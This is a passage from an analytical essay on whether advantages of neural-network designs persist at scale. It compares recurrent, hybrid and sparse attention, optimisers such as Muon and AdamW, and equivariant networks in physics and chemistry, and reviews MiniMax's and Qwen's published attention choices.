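Before the transformer, the standard design for text was the LSTM, a recurrent network (one that updates its memory token by token). The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is the clearest case of a lead that grows with compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. Using data from 230 language models, the earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the transformer's contribution at about sevenfold, but a single figure can't be right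 at every compute budget if the lead grows.

The ranking never changed, though. A team that tested both designs at the smallest budget would have correctly chosen the transformer and only underestimated its value. Gundlach and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility, that some designs may lose to their rivals at small scale but beat them at large scale. Teams that discard whatever loses a small test would never find these designs. None of the designs that lost at small scale in Tay and colleagues' study overtook their rivals at larger scale, but six designs are too few to rule this out.

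The LSTM's smaller exponent may partly reflect how Gundlach and colleagues trained it. Both designs read 128-token sequences, but the error signal that adjusted the LSTM's weights went back only 32 tokens at a time, so it had less opportunity to learn connections between distant tokens. The researchers tuned each design's learning rate separately, trying eight values at each of eleven sizes. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the one-layer version. But they found very little literature on scaling LSTMs and concede that better settings at every size might narrow the gap or even change the exponent.

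Newer recurrent designs compete much better. One is xLSTM, a revised LSTM that processes a training text in parallel. *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, by xLSTM's developers Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), compares it with full-attention transformers in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and training compute varied by a factor of about 30,000. xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformers at every compute budget.

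They suggest that xLSTM leads because it uses less compute to mix information between tokens, which allows a larger model on the same budget. When both designs split their budgets optimally between parameters and text, models with the same number of parameters had nearly the same loss. If this explanation is right, xLSTM's lead depends on the length of the texts, which was 8,192 tokens in the main comparison. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention at that length adds about two-thirds to the operations of a transformer with a width of 1,024, but only a sixth at a width of 4,096. The saving should then shrink as models get wider, unless developers also train them on longer texts.

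The comparison favours xLSTM in two other ways. Beck and colleagues trained both designs with a recipe they had derived from their own 7-billion-parameter xLSTM model. Their transformer baseline also used full attention in every layer, whereas some current transformers save compute by limiting attention in most layers to a window of recent tokens. Even with lower loss, xLSTM may still recall details poorly, as other fixed-memory models do.

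In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding baseline, based on the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 transformer, which already uses windowed attention in three-quarters of its layers. They compared it with a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet network and with a hybrid of one attention layer for every three recurrent ones. They trained each design at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and measured the loss at five amounts of training text for each size. They then fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

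When they let every number in the law vary, the exponents came out as follows:

| Design | α (parameters) | β (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Pure recurrent network | 0.183 | 0.227 |

The uncertainty was too large to tell the exponents apart, so Merrill and colleagues set both exponents to 0.22 for all three designs and refitted the other parameters. The hybrid then had a B of 83.7, clearly below the transformer's 94.9. At that exponent, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as much training text to offset the difference. This is good evidence that the hybrid learns more from each token at these sizes, but weaker evidence about much larger models, because the clear result depends on assuming that the exponents are equal. When the exponents were fitted freely, the transformer had the larger α, so its loss would fall faster as models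 grow, and the hybrid's lead might eventually shrink.

The projection is uncertain. At 10^22 FLOPs, the fitted laws put the hybrid's loss 0.042 below the transformer's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 below to 0.06 above. The researchers then checked the laws against trained models. At 7 billion parameters, the predictions for both designs were within 0.3% of the actual losses, and the hybrid reached the transformer's loss on a collection of web text after training on 35% fewer tokens. For a transformer with 32 billion parameters, the law predicted a loss of 2.05, and the actual loss was 2.02. That error of 0.03 is about as large as the difference in loss between the two designs at 7 billion parameters.

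The pure recurrent network had the lowest estimated loss at small parameter counts, but the hybrid was better at medium and large ones. A team choosing between the two from its smallest models would have picked the wrong one for larger models, even though both are modern designs and Merrill and colleagues trained them under matched conditions.

Linear attention has also scaled better than Performer did, at least on images. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) compared a modified version with standard attention at three model sizes and found similar scaling curves. Tay and colleagues' result for Performer therefore doesn't justify conclusions about all linear attention.

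### Convolution and attention in vision

Convolution builds in assumptions about images that attention has to learn, so it should do best when data are scarce. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested this with over 600 models. They trained each model to classify images, on anywhere from one image per category to the full dataset. They scored the models on how closely their internal activity and errors matched those of primates looking at the same images, rather than on accuracy.

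ResNets and EfficientNets, two families of convolutional networks, matched the primate data fairly well even before training and improved steadily with more images. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and apply attention to them, started lower and needed much more data before they improved. With the full dataset, all the families ended up with similar scores. A network with recurrent connections also had an early lead that faded. The constraints built into the convolutional and recurrent networks saved data and compute but gave no lasting advantage, though the transformers did not overtake them.

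Gokce and Schrimpf attribute the early gap to the strength of each design's built-in assumptions, but their experiment can't separate that cause from differences in training recipes. They trained the vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional family, with the recipes of their original developers, and trained the other models with a single simpler recipe. ConvNeXt started as slowly as the vision transformers even though it is convolutional, so the early gap follows the division between recipes as closely as it follows the strength of the assumptions. The experiment also measured resemblance to primates, and a design could lose its lead on that measure while keeping it on accuracy.

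### Optimisers

An optimiser adjusts a network's parameters during training and influences which solution the network reaches. Most developers have used AdamW, which scales each parameter's adjustment separately, based on that parameter's recent gradients. Newer optimisers such as Muon treat all the weights of a layer as one matrix. If the proposed change to that matrix is UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strength of the change in each independent direction, Muon applies roughly UVᵀ instead. The matrix then changes by about the same amount in every direction, including those where the proposed change was weak.

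Developers of new optimisers have often claimed that their methods train models up to twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could double its speed on a small model, so many of the claimed gains came from a weak baseline. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best optimisers were up to 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The researchers also fitted a curve to 16 runs and predicted from it that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter.

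The ranking among the new optimisers also depended on the amount of training text. Muon was best at up to four times the compute-optimal amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Loss curves sometimes crossed late in training, as the learning rate fell towards zero, so a comparison halfway through could pick the wrong optimiser.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disagree that the gain shrinks as models grow. They found that Muon, Soap and a third optimiser, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They argue that other teams' gains faded because settings that suited the small models didn't suit the large ones. They choose the learning rate so that each step changes a layer's output by a similar amount at any width. When a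 square layer doubles in width, this rule halves the learning rate for Adam-type optimisers but leaves Muon's unchanged. When they scaled the settings incorrectly, their own speed-up quickly vanished too.

Wen and colleagues chose their settings at 1.2 billion parameters using a fitted formula for how the best settings change with size, rather than reusing their small-model settings. But they describe checking the formula with a full search at that size only for AdamW, where it came very close to the best result. If the formula was less accurate for Muon, the comparison would have favoured AdamW. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Qiu and colleagues note that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in estimated compute. With that exponent, the difference between speed-ups of 1.4 and 1.1 is about 1.2% of the loss, which a moderately bad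 learning rate could produce.

Later results suggest that Muon's advantage lasts as models grow, but none of them settles the matter. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found a speed-up of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20–30% for a version that keeps the overall size of the weights fixed. At 8 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter, close to where Wen and colleagues expected Muon to fall behind, this version finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the experimenters chose the settings of both runs by hand. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts hybrid with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token. It also reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW, but the Muon run processed twice as much text per step. AdamW becomes unstable with such large batches,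 so some of Muon's value at scale may be that it lets developers use more chips at once.

*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a variant of Muon and found that comparisons without proper tuning exaggerated its benefit about tenfold. The small benefit that remained increased with model size. That trend is based on only three sizes, the largest with 15 million active parameters, so it is weak evidence about production models.

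Whether an optimiser keeps its lead also depends on what one measures. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on image-generating models of four sizes, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had a lower loss after the same number of steps at every size, but each of its steps took longer, and over much of the training AdamW reached a given loss in less time. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared language models after fine-tuning, a further round of training for particular uses. Muon was ahead when the original training had used little text, but AdamW overtook it when there had been a lot. AdamW needed fewer tokens per parameter to overtake Muon in larger models. A developer who wants the best fine-tuned model could therefore choose the wrong optimiser even with a perfect forecast of the pretraining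 loss.

Designers usually adopt several improvements together, and their separate gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues measured each step from an LSTM to a modern transformer on its own, and the product of the gains was 21.7, but making all the changes at once gave a gain of only 7.9. An optimiser that helps an old architecture may therefore help a new one less, even at the same size.

### The comparisons side by side

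In this table, "no" means that the same design stayed ahead throughout the range tested.

| Comparison | Range tested | Did the ranking change? | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and ten or so alternatives (Tay and colleagues) | 15M–40B parameters | Yes: one of five early leaders was still ahead at its largest size | Same number of steps and same recipe for every model |
| LSTM and transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.6M–29M parameters | No: the transformer's lead grew | LSTM's training signal covered only 32 tokens |
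| xLSTM and transformer (Beck and colleagues) | 80M–7B parameters | No | xLSTM's own recipe; full attention in every baseline layer |
| Hybrid and transformer (Merrill and colleagues) | 60M–1B parameters, checked at 7B | No, but the hybrid overtook the pure recurrent network | Exponents too uncertain to compare |
| Convolution and attention in vision (Gokce and Schrimpf) | One image per category to the full dataset | The families converged | Different training recipes |
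| Muon and AdamW (Wen and colleagues) | 0.1B–1.2B parameters | No: Muon's lead shrank | Extrapolated settings at the largest size |
| Muon and AdamW (Qiu and colleagues) | 190M–1.4B parameters | No: Muon's lead stayed steady | Result depends on the rule for scaling settings |
| Muon and AdamW for images (*Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*) | 1.3B–15B parameters | Not with size, but AdamW was often faster by the clock | Extra time per Muon step |

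## Testing structure that is known to be true

When a structure such as convolution loses its lead at scale, it is hard to tell whether its assumption was slightly false or something else went wrong. Symmetry in physics allows a cleaner test. An isolated molecule has the same energy in every orientation, so a network that always predicts the same energy when the molecule is rotated makes no false assumption. The forces on the atoms rotate with the molecule, and an equivariant network is built to guarantee that its predicted forces do too.

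A true constraint of this kind can't exclude the right answer. If a network with the constraint still does worse than one without it after a large training run, there are only a few possible reasons: its layers may need too many operations, run slowly on the available chips, be hard to train, or restrict the network more than the symmetry requires.

### Building the symmetry in, or training on rotated copies

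The usual alternative to equivariant layers is data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of each example. Suppose two atoms lie in a plane and their energy is the square of the distance between them. If the second atom is at (x, y) relative to the first, the energy is x² + y². A model whose only input is the squared distance has one weight to learn, the k in k(x² + y²). A single example, with the second atom at (1, 0) and an energy of 1, determines that k = 1.

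An unconstrained model might fit ax² + bxy + cy² instead. The same example shows only that a = 1. Rotating it by 90 degrees gives an atom at (0, 1), still with energy 1, which shows that c = 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives an atom at (0.71, 0.71), also with energy 1, which shows that b = 0. The unconstrained model learns the same formula without another energy measurement, but it needs three training examples where the constrained model needed one.

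With many atoms in three dimensions, a network is trained on only some of the possible rotations, so it learns the symmetry approximately. But it can use ordinary layers, which run quickly on chips. Designers can therefore use compute either to learn the symmetry or to run slower layers that enforce it.

### A lead that stayed roughly constant

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off on simulated collisions. Each scene contains 3 to 10 rigid objects whose surfaces are made of small triangles, about 5,500 per scene. The network receives the objects' positions at two moments and predicts their positions at a third. The physics is the same in every orientation because the direction of gravity is an input that rotates with the scene, and the symmetry would not hold if "down" were fixed.

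They compared an ordinary transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, or GATr, which has a similar layout but whose features represent positions, directions and rotations in a way that guarantees equivariance. Both networks ignored the order of the triangles and moved each object as a rigid body, so even the "unstructured" one contained a good deal of correct knowledge. With training compute C between 10^16 and 10^19 FLOPs, and the best split between model size and training length, the fitted laws were

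L(C) = 1.03/C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer

L(C) = 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one

The equivariant network had about half the loss throughout. The 95% intervals for the two exponents overlap almost completely (0.213–0.284 and 0.212–0.267), so the experiment provides no evidence that symmetry changed the exponent. By these fits, the ordinary transformer needs about 21 times as much compute to match the equivariant one at 10^16 FLOPs, and about 9 times as much at 10^19. If extrapolated, the fitted curves cross near 10^27 FLOPs, but the exponents are so uncertain that the curves could cross much earlier or never.

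Needing a ninth as many operations doesn't necessarily make the equivariant network nine times faster to train. It performs about 61 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for the ordinary network, and its many small operations use the chips inefficiently. Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same nominal number of FLOPs could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. With their code, this difference could cancel most of the equivariant network's advantage.

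They then fixed the compute at 10^18 FLOPs and varied the number of distinct examples. With few examples, which the networks saw thousands of times, the equivariant network was far ahead of the ordinary one, but augmenting the data with rotated copies closed the gap. When the networks saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network still led. So augmentation matched the equivariant network's data efficiency but not its compute efficiency. This makes sense, because rotated copies add little when every example is already new.

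### A lead that grew with compute

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) got a different answer for molecules in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. Their networks predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which chemists otherwise get from slow quantum-mechanical calculations. They trained four network designs on up to 34 million examples, using each example once. All four pass messages between nearby atoms but represent geometry differently.

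| Design | How it represents geometry | Compute exponent | Loss removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | raw relative positions, no symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | higher-order features that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

A vector records one direction, while eSEN's higher-order features can describe more complicated arrangements of neighbours. In the fits, eSEN's loss is about a quarter lower than the unconstrained network's at 10^15 FLOPs and more than three-quarters lower at 10^17. The more structured designs also had steeper curves when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours of chip time, so their advantage isn't an artifact of counting operations.

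They also tested whether an unconstrained network could get the better exponent by other means. They trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes. The network overfitted without augmentation, and its loss stopped following the curve. Adding augmentation returned the exponent to about 0.14, the same as with fresh data. They also tried penalizing wrong predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule, which left the compute exponent unchanged but required six times as much compute per training example. Averaging predictions over several rotations at test time lowered the loss by a constant factor. None of these methods matched the exponent of the equivariant designs.

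Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers shouldn't leave a model to discover symmetry for itself. Their results support this for the designs they tested, but I think more of the gain comes from how much geometry a network can represent while respecting the symmetry than from the symmetry alone. EGNN and eSEN are both equivariant, yet EGNN's exponent is much closer to the unconstrained network's than to eSEN's. Raising the highest order of eSEN's features from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent, although both versions obey the symmetry equally well. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, the exponent depends on the dimension of the data, so removing three rotational degrees of freedom from a molecule with dozens of atoms would hardly change it.

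This may also explain part of the disagreement with Brehmer and colleagues. GATr's features are more like EGNN's vectors than like eSEN's higher-order features, and EGNN's exponent was only 0.03 above the unconstrained network's. The collision experiment couldn't have detected a difference that small.

The molecular comparison was also less closely matched. GemNet-OC could use atoms up to 10 ångströms apart, while the others had a limit of 6. The unconstrained network had only 5 layers, compared with EGNN's 12, because deeper versions of it did worse. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers, which became unstable on this task, and every model had to fit on a single chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. The result therefore doesn't show how the equivariant designs would do against the strongest possible unconstrained model.

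### Successful models without the symmetry

Two well-known systems from 2024 do not build in equivariance. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, by Wang, Elhag and colleagues, generates conformers, the three-dimensional shapes that a molecule can take. According to Brehmer and colleagues, both teams found no benefit in equivariant designs and used ordinary networks with data augmentation.

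The success of AlphaFold 3 can't be credited to removing the symmetry, because the method of generating structures and the range of the task changed too. *Machine-Learning Scaling Laws for LHC Physics* (Vigl, 2026), a talk to particle physicists, has a slide under the heading of the bitter lesson on which the three versions of AlphaFold go from high to medium to low inductive bias. The same slide shows that AlphaFold 2 combined a transformer with a separate structure module. AlphaFold 3 handles several kinds of molecule and uses a diffusion transformer, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The conformer work has the same difficulty. Its subtitle includes the phrase "simplified scalable conformer generation", and a method redesigned to be simpler and easier to enlarge differs from its predecessors in more than symmetry.

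These systems show that a large model can succeed without equivariance, but not whether the same model would have done better or worse with it. Generating protein structures may also require equivariance less than predicting energy does, because a generated protein is equally correct in any orientation. A network that predicts energy must return the same number for every orientation, so any variation is an error.

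Among atomic-simulation models, where that stricter requirement applies, developers were still divided in 2025 over whether to build in equivariance. UMA, a family of models for molecules and materials, uses the equivariant network eSEN as its backbone, while Orb-v3 belongs to a non-equivariant family. According to Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, Orb-v3's developers kept the symmetry as a soft preference by penalizing changes in the output under very small rotations. Orb's developers had also added a pretraining stage in which the network learns to remove noise, so comparing UMA with Orb can't isolate the value of equivariance either.

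Developers also relax a second exact constraint on these systems. The force on an atom is determined by how the energy changes as the atom moves, so a network that predicts energy needs no separate output for forces. But computing forces this way makes training take more compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe a compromise in which the network first learns to predict forces directly, and its developers then remove that output and fine-tune the network to derive forces from the energy. Developers thus leave out a true constraint during the most compute-intensive part of training and restore it at the end, whereas Chung advised researchers to add structure now and remove it later.

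### A symmetry that the detector breaks

The choice is harder in particle physics. Colliding protons produce narrow sprays of particles called jets, and a program called a tagger works out what kind of particle started each one. The underlying laws obey Lorentz symmetry, meaning they are the same in every direction and for observers moving at different constant speeds. But the recorded data don't obey the symmetry exactly, because the beam has a particular direction and the detector has a particular shape. Equivariant taggers therefore also receive reference directions, from which they can learn how the data depart from the symmetry.

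Favaro, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers*, compared an ordinary transformer with several symmetry-based designs on three sets of about 100 million simulated jets. The models had from about 40,000 to over 40 million parameters. Every run lasted a million steps, which for the largest ordinary transformer comes to roughly 6 × 10^18 FLOPs. The best design overall was L-GATr-slim, a simplified relative of GATr. For each design they fitted the loss that it would approach if only the number of parameters grew:

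| Dataset | Inputs besides energy and momentum | Ordinary transformer | L-GATr-slim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLASTop | none | 0.234 | 0.220 |
| JetClass | particle type and track displacement | 0.403 | 0.371 |
| JetSet | 19 further measurements | 0.420 | 0.420 |

Lorentz symmetry helped when the answer depended on the geometry of the momenta. On JetSet, the most useful inputs describe how far a particle's track passes from the collision point. The networks treat these distances as plain numbers, so the symmetry doesn't constrain how they are used, and the symmetric networks' lead almost disappeared.

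On JetClass the ordinary transformer had the larger exponent for parameters, 0.70 against 0.55, because its loss leveled off quickly at a worse value. Ranking the two designs by exponent would therefore have led to the wrong choice. Favaro and colleagues kept the data and the number of steps fixed, so more data or longer training might lower the limits in the table.

The ranking also depended on how quickly the tagger had to run. When an ordinary processor had at most a millisecond per jet, the plain transformer was best on ATLASTop and JetClass, but with more time L-GATr-slim was best. Physicists may have to work within such limits, so the right choice can differ between two laboratories with the same task.

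A later study, *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), describes how to compare taggers fairly at scale, but it includes no symmetry-based design. Within one family of transformers, it compares training only on jet classification with training on four auxiliary tasks as well, and it compares five increasingly detailed sets of inputs. The study used 2,938 training runs, totaling about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOPs, with up to 7.7 billion different jets available.

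The rankings didn't change over the range measured. The auxiliary tasks lowered the classification loss at every budget, as did each addition to the inputs. The curves for different inputs were almost parallel, except for the least detailed inputs, which were already near their limit. Among the rest, more detail gave a steady advantage but barely changed the exponent.

The method should carry over to equivariant designs, although this stability doesn't. With the auxiliary tasks, the best learning rate at the reference setting was about twice as high, and the best split of compute used a larger model and less data. Giving both versions the same settings would have put one at a disadvantage. *How to scale your HEP ML models* therefore recommends fixing only the budget and tuning the model size, amount of data, learning rate and batch size for each design. Favaro and colleagues checked that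 their shared learning rates were close to optimal, but they trained every model size for the same number of steps, as Tay and colleagues did with language models.

Measuring a scaling exponent also requires enough data. In the October study, the loss began to follow its long-run curve only after a few hundred million jets. Before that, even a network with 10,000 parameters kept improving quickly with more data, so model size hardly constrained the result. A power law could fit smaller datasets well and still have the wrong exponent. The threshold varies with the task, but this result is a reason to distrust exponents from public datasets of 100 million jets, even where the ranking of the designs is clear.

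### Which explanations can be checked before a large run

Scarce data can't be the only reason symmetry helps, because Brehmer and colleagues found an advantage even when the networks saw each example only once, as did Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. When examples repeated, augmentation closed the gap in the collision experiment, but in the molecular one eSEN's lead over the augmented network kept growing with compute. A team can check how much of its own advantage comes from scarcity by training both designs on several fractions of the data and augmenting the data for the ordinary network. If the lead disappears, augmentation can probably achieve the same result with fewer resources.

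The required accuracy matters more. In the collision and molecule experiments, the fitted losses had no visible floor, so a network could keep improving by representing geometry more precisely. In JetSet, the remaining error depended mostly on other information. A designer can check which case applies by adding the inputs to a medium-sized model one group at a time and seeing when the symmetric design's lead shrinks. Favaro and colleagues did this with models of about 1.4 million parameters, and on JetSet the designs performed similarly, as they did at larger sizes.

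Time per operation is the easiest to measure, because a few training steps at the intended size show how fast a design runs. The measurement applies only to the current code, though. On JetClass, much of the extra time needed to train L-GATr came from how its symmetry was implemented rather than from the symmetry itself. Training originally took 166 hours, 11 times as long as the ordinary transformer. Better code cut this to 57 hours, while the transformer's time fell from 15 hours to 9. L-GATr-slim, which drops the more complicated geometric features, took 16 hours and was just as accurate.

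Number formats can also change how long a model's calculations take, because chips work faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. The ordinary transformer lost no accuracy at 16 bits, but the equivariant designs lost so much that Favaro and colleagues kept them at 32 bits. Earlier work on a much smaller dataset had found only a small loss, so a small-scale test would have missed the problem.

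Optimisation difficulty is the hardest problem to rule out beforehand. One equivariant design, LLoCa, gives each particle its own frame of reference and converts features between frames inside the attention layers. With 4 blocks of layers and 40,000 parameters, it trained as smoothly as an ordinary transformer, but it became much less stable when scaled to 17 blocks and 50 million parameters.

The large network was less stable than the ordinary transformer because changing between frames that move relative to each other multiplies the average squared size of a feature by γ². The factor γ is 1 for a pure rotation and grows as the relative speed approaches that of light. The increase builds up from block to block, so it is hardly visible in a shallow network. Dividing by γ at each conversion made the large network about as stable as the ordinary transformer. Somebody studying the equations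 could have predicted this failure, even though it was not apparent in small training runs.

Nobody has compared these designs at the amounts of compute physicists are now considering. In his talk, Vigl sketched a task for an AI research assistant, which would use eight chips for a week to derive compute scaling laws for symmetry-based taggers and an ordinary transformer, then recommend one for a training run of about 10^23 FLOPs. At the chip speed he gives, the week would supply less than 6 × 10^21 FLOPs for all the runs combined, so the recommendation would rest on extrapolating the curves well over 18-fold in compute. That speed also assumes 16-bit numbers, which the equivariant designs in Favaro and colleagues' study couldn't use without losing accuracy, so the equivariant designs would get less training in the same week.

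## What developers report from large training runs

Some companies that train the largest models publish part of what they learn about how structures behave at full size. The most detailed account is about attention and comes from MiniMax, a Chinese developer that has changed its mind on the subject twice.

### MiniMax's linear-attention hybrid

MiniMax's pretraining lead, Haohai Sun, described the company's experience with hybrid attention in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, a post that Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) dates to October 2025. MiniMax-Text-01, one of the company's earlier models, was a hybrid, with full attention in some layers and, in others, Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention whose memory fades at a fixed rate. Small hybrids did as well as full-attention models on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU, the reasoning collection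 BBH, the mathematics test MATH and the long-text test LongBench.

At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, where an answer depends on linking several pieces of information. MiniMax developed substitute measures for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun didn't know whether those measures would still track performance in larger models, or whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses, because MiniMax hadn't run the experiments. The next model, MiniMax-M1, kept Lightning Attention, but M2 went back to full attention in all 62 layers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOPs, nearly three times Chinchilla's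 training compute.

Neither Sun nor the technical report gives scores for the multi-hop deficit, or the model sizes at which MiniMax looked for it. The hybrid's disadvantage may have grown with model size. Or it may have been present in small models too, but hidden because small models of every design fail at such tasks, as they did on Allen-Zhu's two-step birth-year questions. In that case, more small runs scored on the usual tests wouldn't have revealed it, though an artificial task might have.

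Besides quality, immature software was a reason for dropping the hybrid. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once a text exceeds a few thousand tokens. But Sun explains that existing versions spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory, which leaves the chips' arithmetic units idle. They also lose accuracy when developers store their memory in low-precision numbers. And they didn't yet work well with two common ways of saving money: reusing stored results from earlier in a conversation, and speculative decoding, in which a fast predictor drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Sun thought all of these problems were solvable. M2 therefore returned to full attention partly because of the state of software in 2025, which is weak evidence about how linear attention scales.

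### The sliding-window experiments

MiniMax also tried a different kind of hybrid for M2, with sliding-window attention, the kind that covers only recent tokens. The team took a model that had already trained with full attention, switched part of its attention to sliding windows, and trained it further on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. They varied the proportion of full attention, the position encoding and whether the mixing happened between layers or within them. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* compares one such hybrid with the full-attention baseline before fine-tuning:

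| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Word extraction, 32K tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Word extraction, 128K tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Retrieving several items, 128K tokens | 99 | 93 |

The word-extraction test measures whether a model can find the most common words in a long list. The hybrid also scored much lower on translation from material supplied in the prompt, with 45.0 against 60.0 in one direction and 27.2 against 44.8 in the other.

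The hybrid's weakness in extraction appeared only on longer texts. Tests of up to 32,000 tokens would have shown identical extraction scores for both models, whatever their size. The results after fine-tuning were harder to interpret. The hybrid scored 50.2 to the baseline's 54.7 on a test of fixing real software. On two simulated customer-service tests, it scored lower on one (21.0 to 32.5) and higher on the other (67.5 to 62.3). MiniMax concludes that the hybrid was significantly worse on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens and about equal on shorter ones.

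Sun attributes the results to certain attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) that learn early in training to fetch information from far back and that later training can hardly change. A window cuts those heads off from the distant tokens they rely on. MiniMax tried to identify these heads so that it could leave them with full attention, but Sun found it nearly impossible to find them all. If he is right, the experiments show the harm done by converting a finished full-attention model. A hybrid trained with windows from the start could learn to fetch distant information in the layers that keep full attention.

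### What M3 adopted

MiniMax released M3 in mid-2026 with neither linear attention nor sliding windows. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method it uses, which divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each position, a small added component gives every earlier token a rough relevance score and keeps the 16 blocks with the highest-scoring tokens. Ordinary attention then runs over those blocks, which contain at most 2,048 tokens. The scoring still takes work that grows with the square of the text's length, but it takes so little compute that at a million tokens the whole attention computation needs 28.4 times fewer operations per token.

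The model keeps its stored numbers for every token and reads only some of them, so the memory limit on linear attention doesn't apply. It can also read tokens at any distance, which a model limited to a window can't.

The published evidence is a controlled comparison of sparse and full attention in models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. Each run took about 10^23 FLOPs, a sixteenth of what M2 took. The sparse model's loss nearly matched the full-attention model's throughout training. A second sparse model started from a full-attention checkpoint after 2.6 trillion tokens and trained on the rest with sparse attention. Lai and colleagues then trained it on another 140 billion tokens of long text and tested it at 128,000 tokens. It scored 72.12 to full attention's 72.00 on one collection of long-text tests and 45.93 to 46.53 on another.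 These differences are smaller than the 2 to 4 points that Allen-Zhu saw from random variation alone in smaller models. The sliding-window hybrid's 18-point drop on word extraction is far too large to attribute to such variation.

The second model was also converted from a full-attention model, so conversion by itself doesn't explain the loss of long-range retrieval with windows. Heads that learned to attend to distant tokens can presumably keep doing so if the selection still includes the blocks they need.

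The evidence has gaps. Lai and colleagues still list a "residual long-context retrieval gap" as unresolved. According to MiniMax's model card, M3 has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, so it is roughly four times as large as the models in the comparison. It also accepts a million tokens, about eight times the length of the longest quality test in the paper. In announcing M3, MiniMax claimed that sparse attention matched full attention on the "vast majority of capabilities", but didn't name the exceptions. It also advertised speed-ups over M2 of more than 9-fold for reading a prompt and 15-fold for writing, which can't be credited to the attention method alone because the two models differ in other ways. Against full attention in the same model, Lai and colleagues measured speed-ups of 14.2-fold for reading and 7.6-fold for writing.

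### Developers who kept linear layers

Alibaba's Qwen team made the opposite choice. Its Qwen3.5 models repeat a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers (linear attention that corrects its memory) and one full-attention layer. Qwen reports the same layout for a model with 35 billion parameters and for the flagship with 397 billion.

The team's later report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), compares three models, each with 25 billion parameters (3 billion active) and trained on 480 billion tokens. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the full-attention model on eight of nine standard tests, averaging 53.8 against 49.9, while a sliding-window hybrid averaged 51.2. These gains are larger than most architectural changes produce. But each run used under 10^22 FLOPs, less than a tenth of the compute in MiniMax's sparse-attention comparison, and none of the nine tests covered long texts.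 Three of them (MMLU, BBH and MATH) were among the tests that MiniMax's first hybrid had passed before its weakness appeared. The comparison is good evidence that the Gated DeltaNet hybrid learns short-text skills efficiently, but it doesn't resolve MiniMax's complaint.

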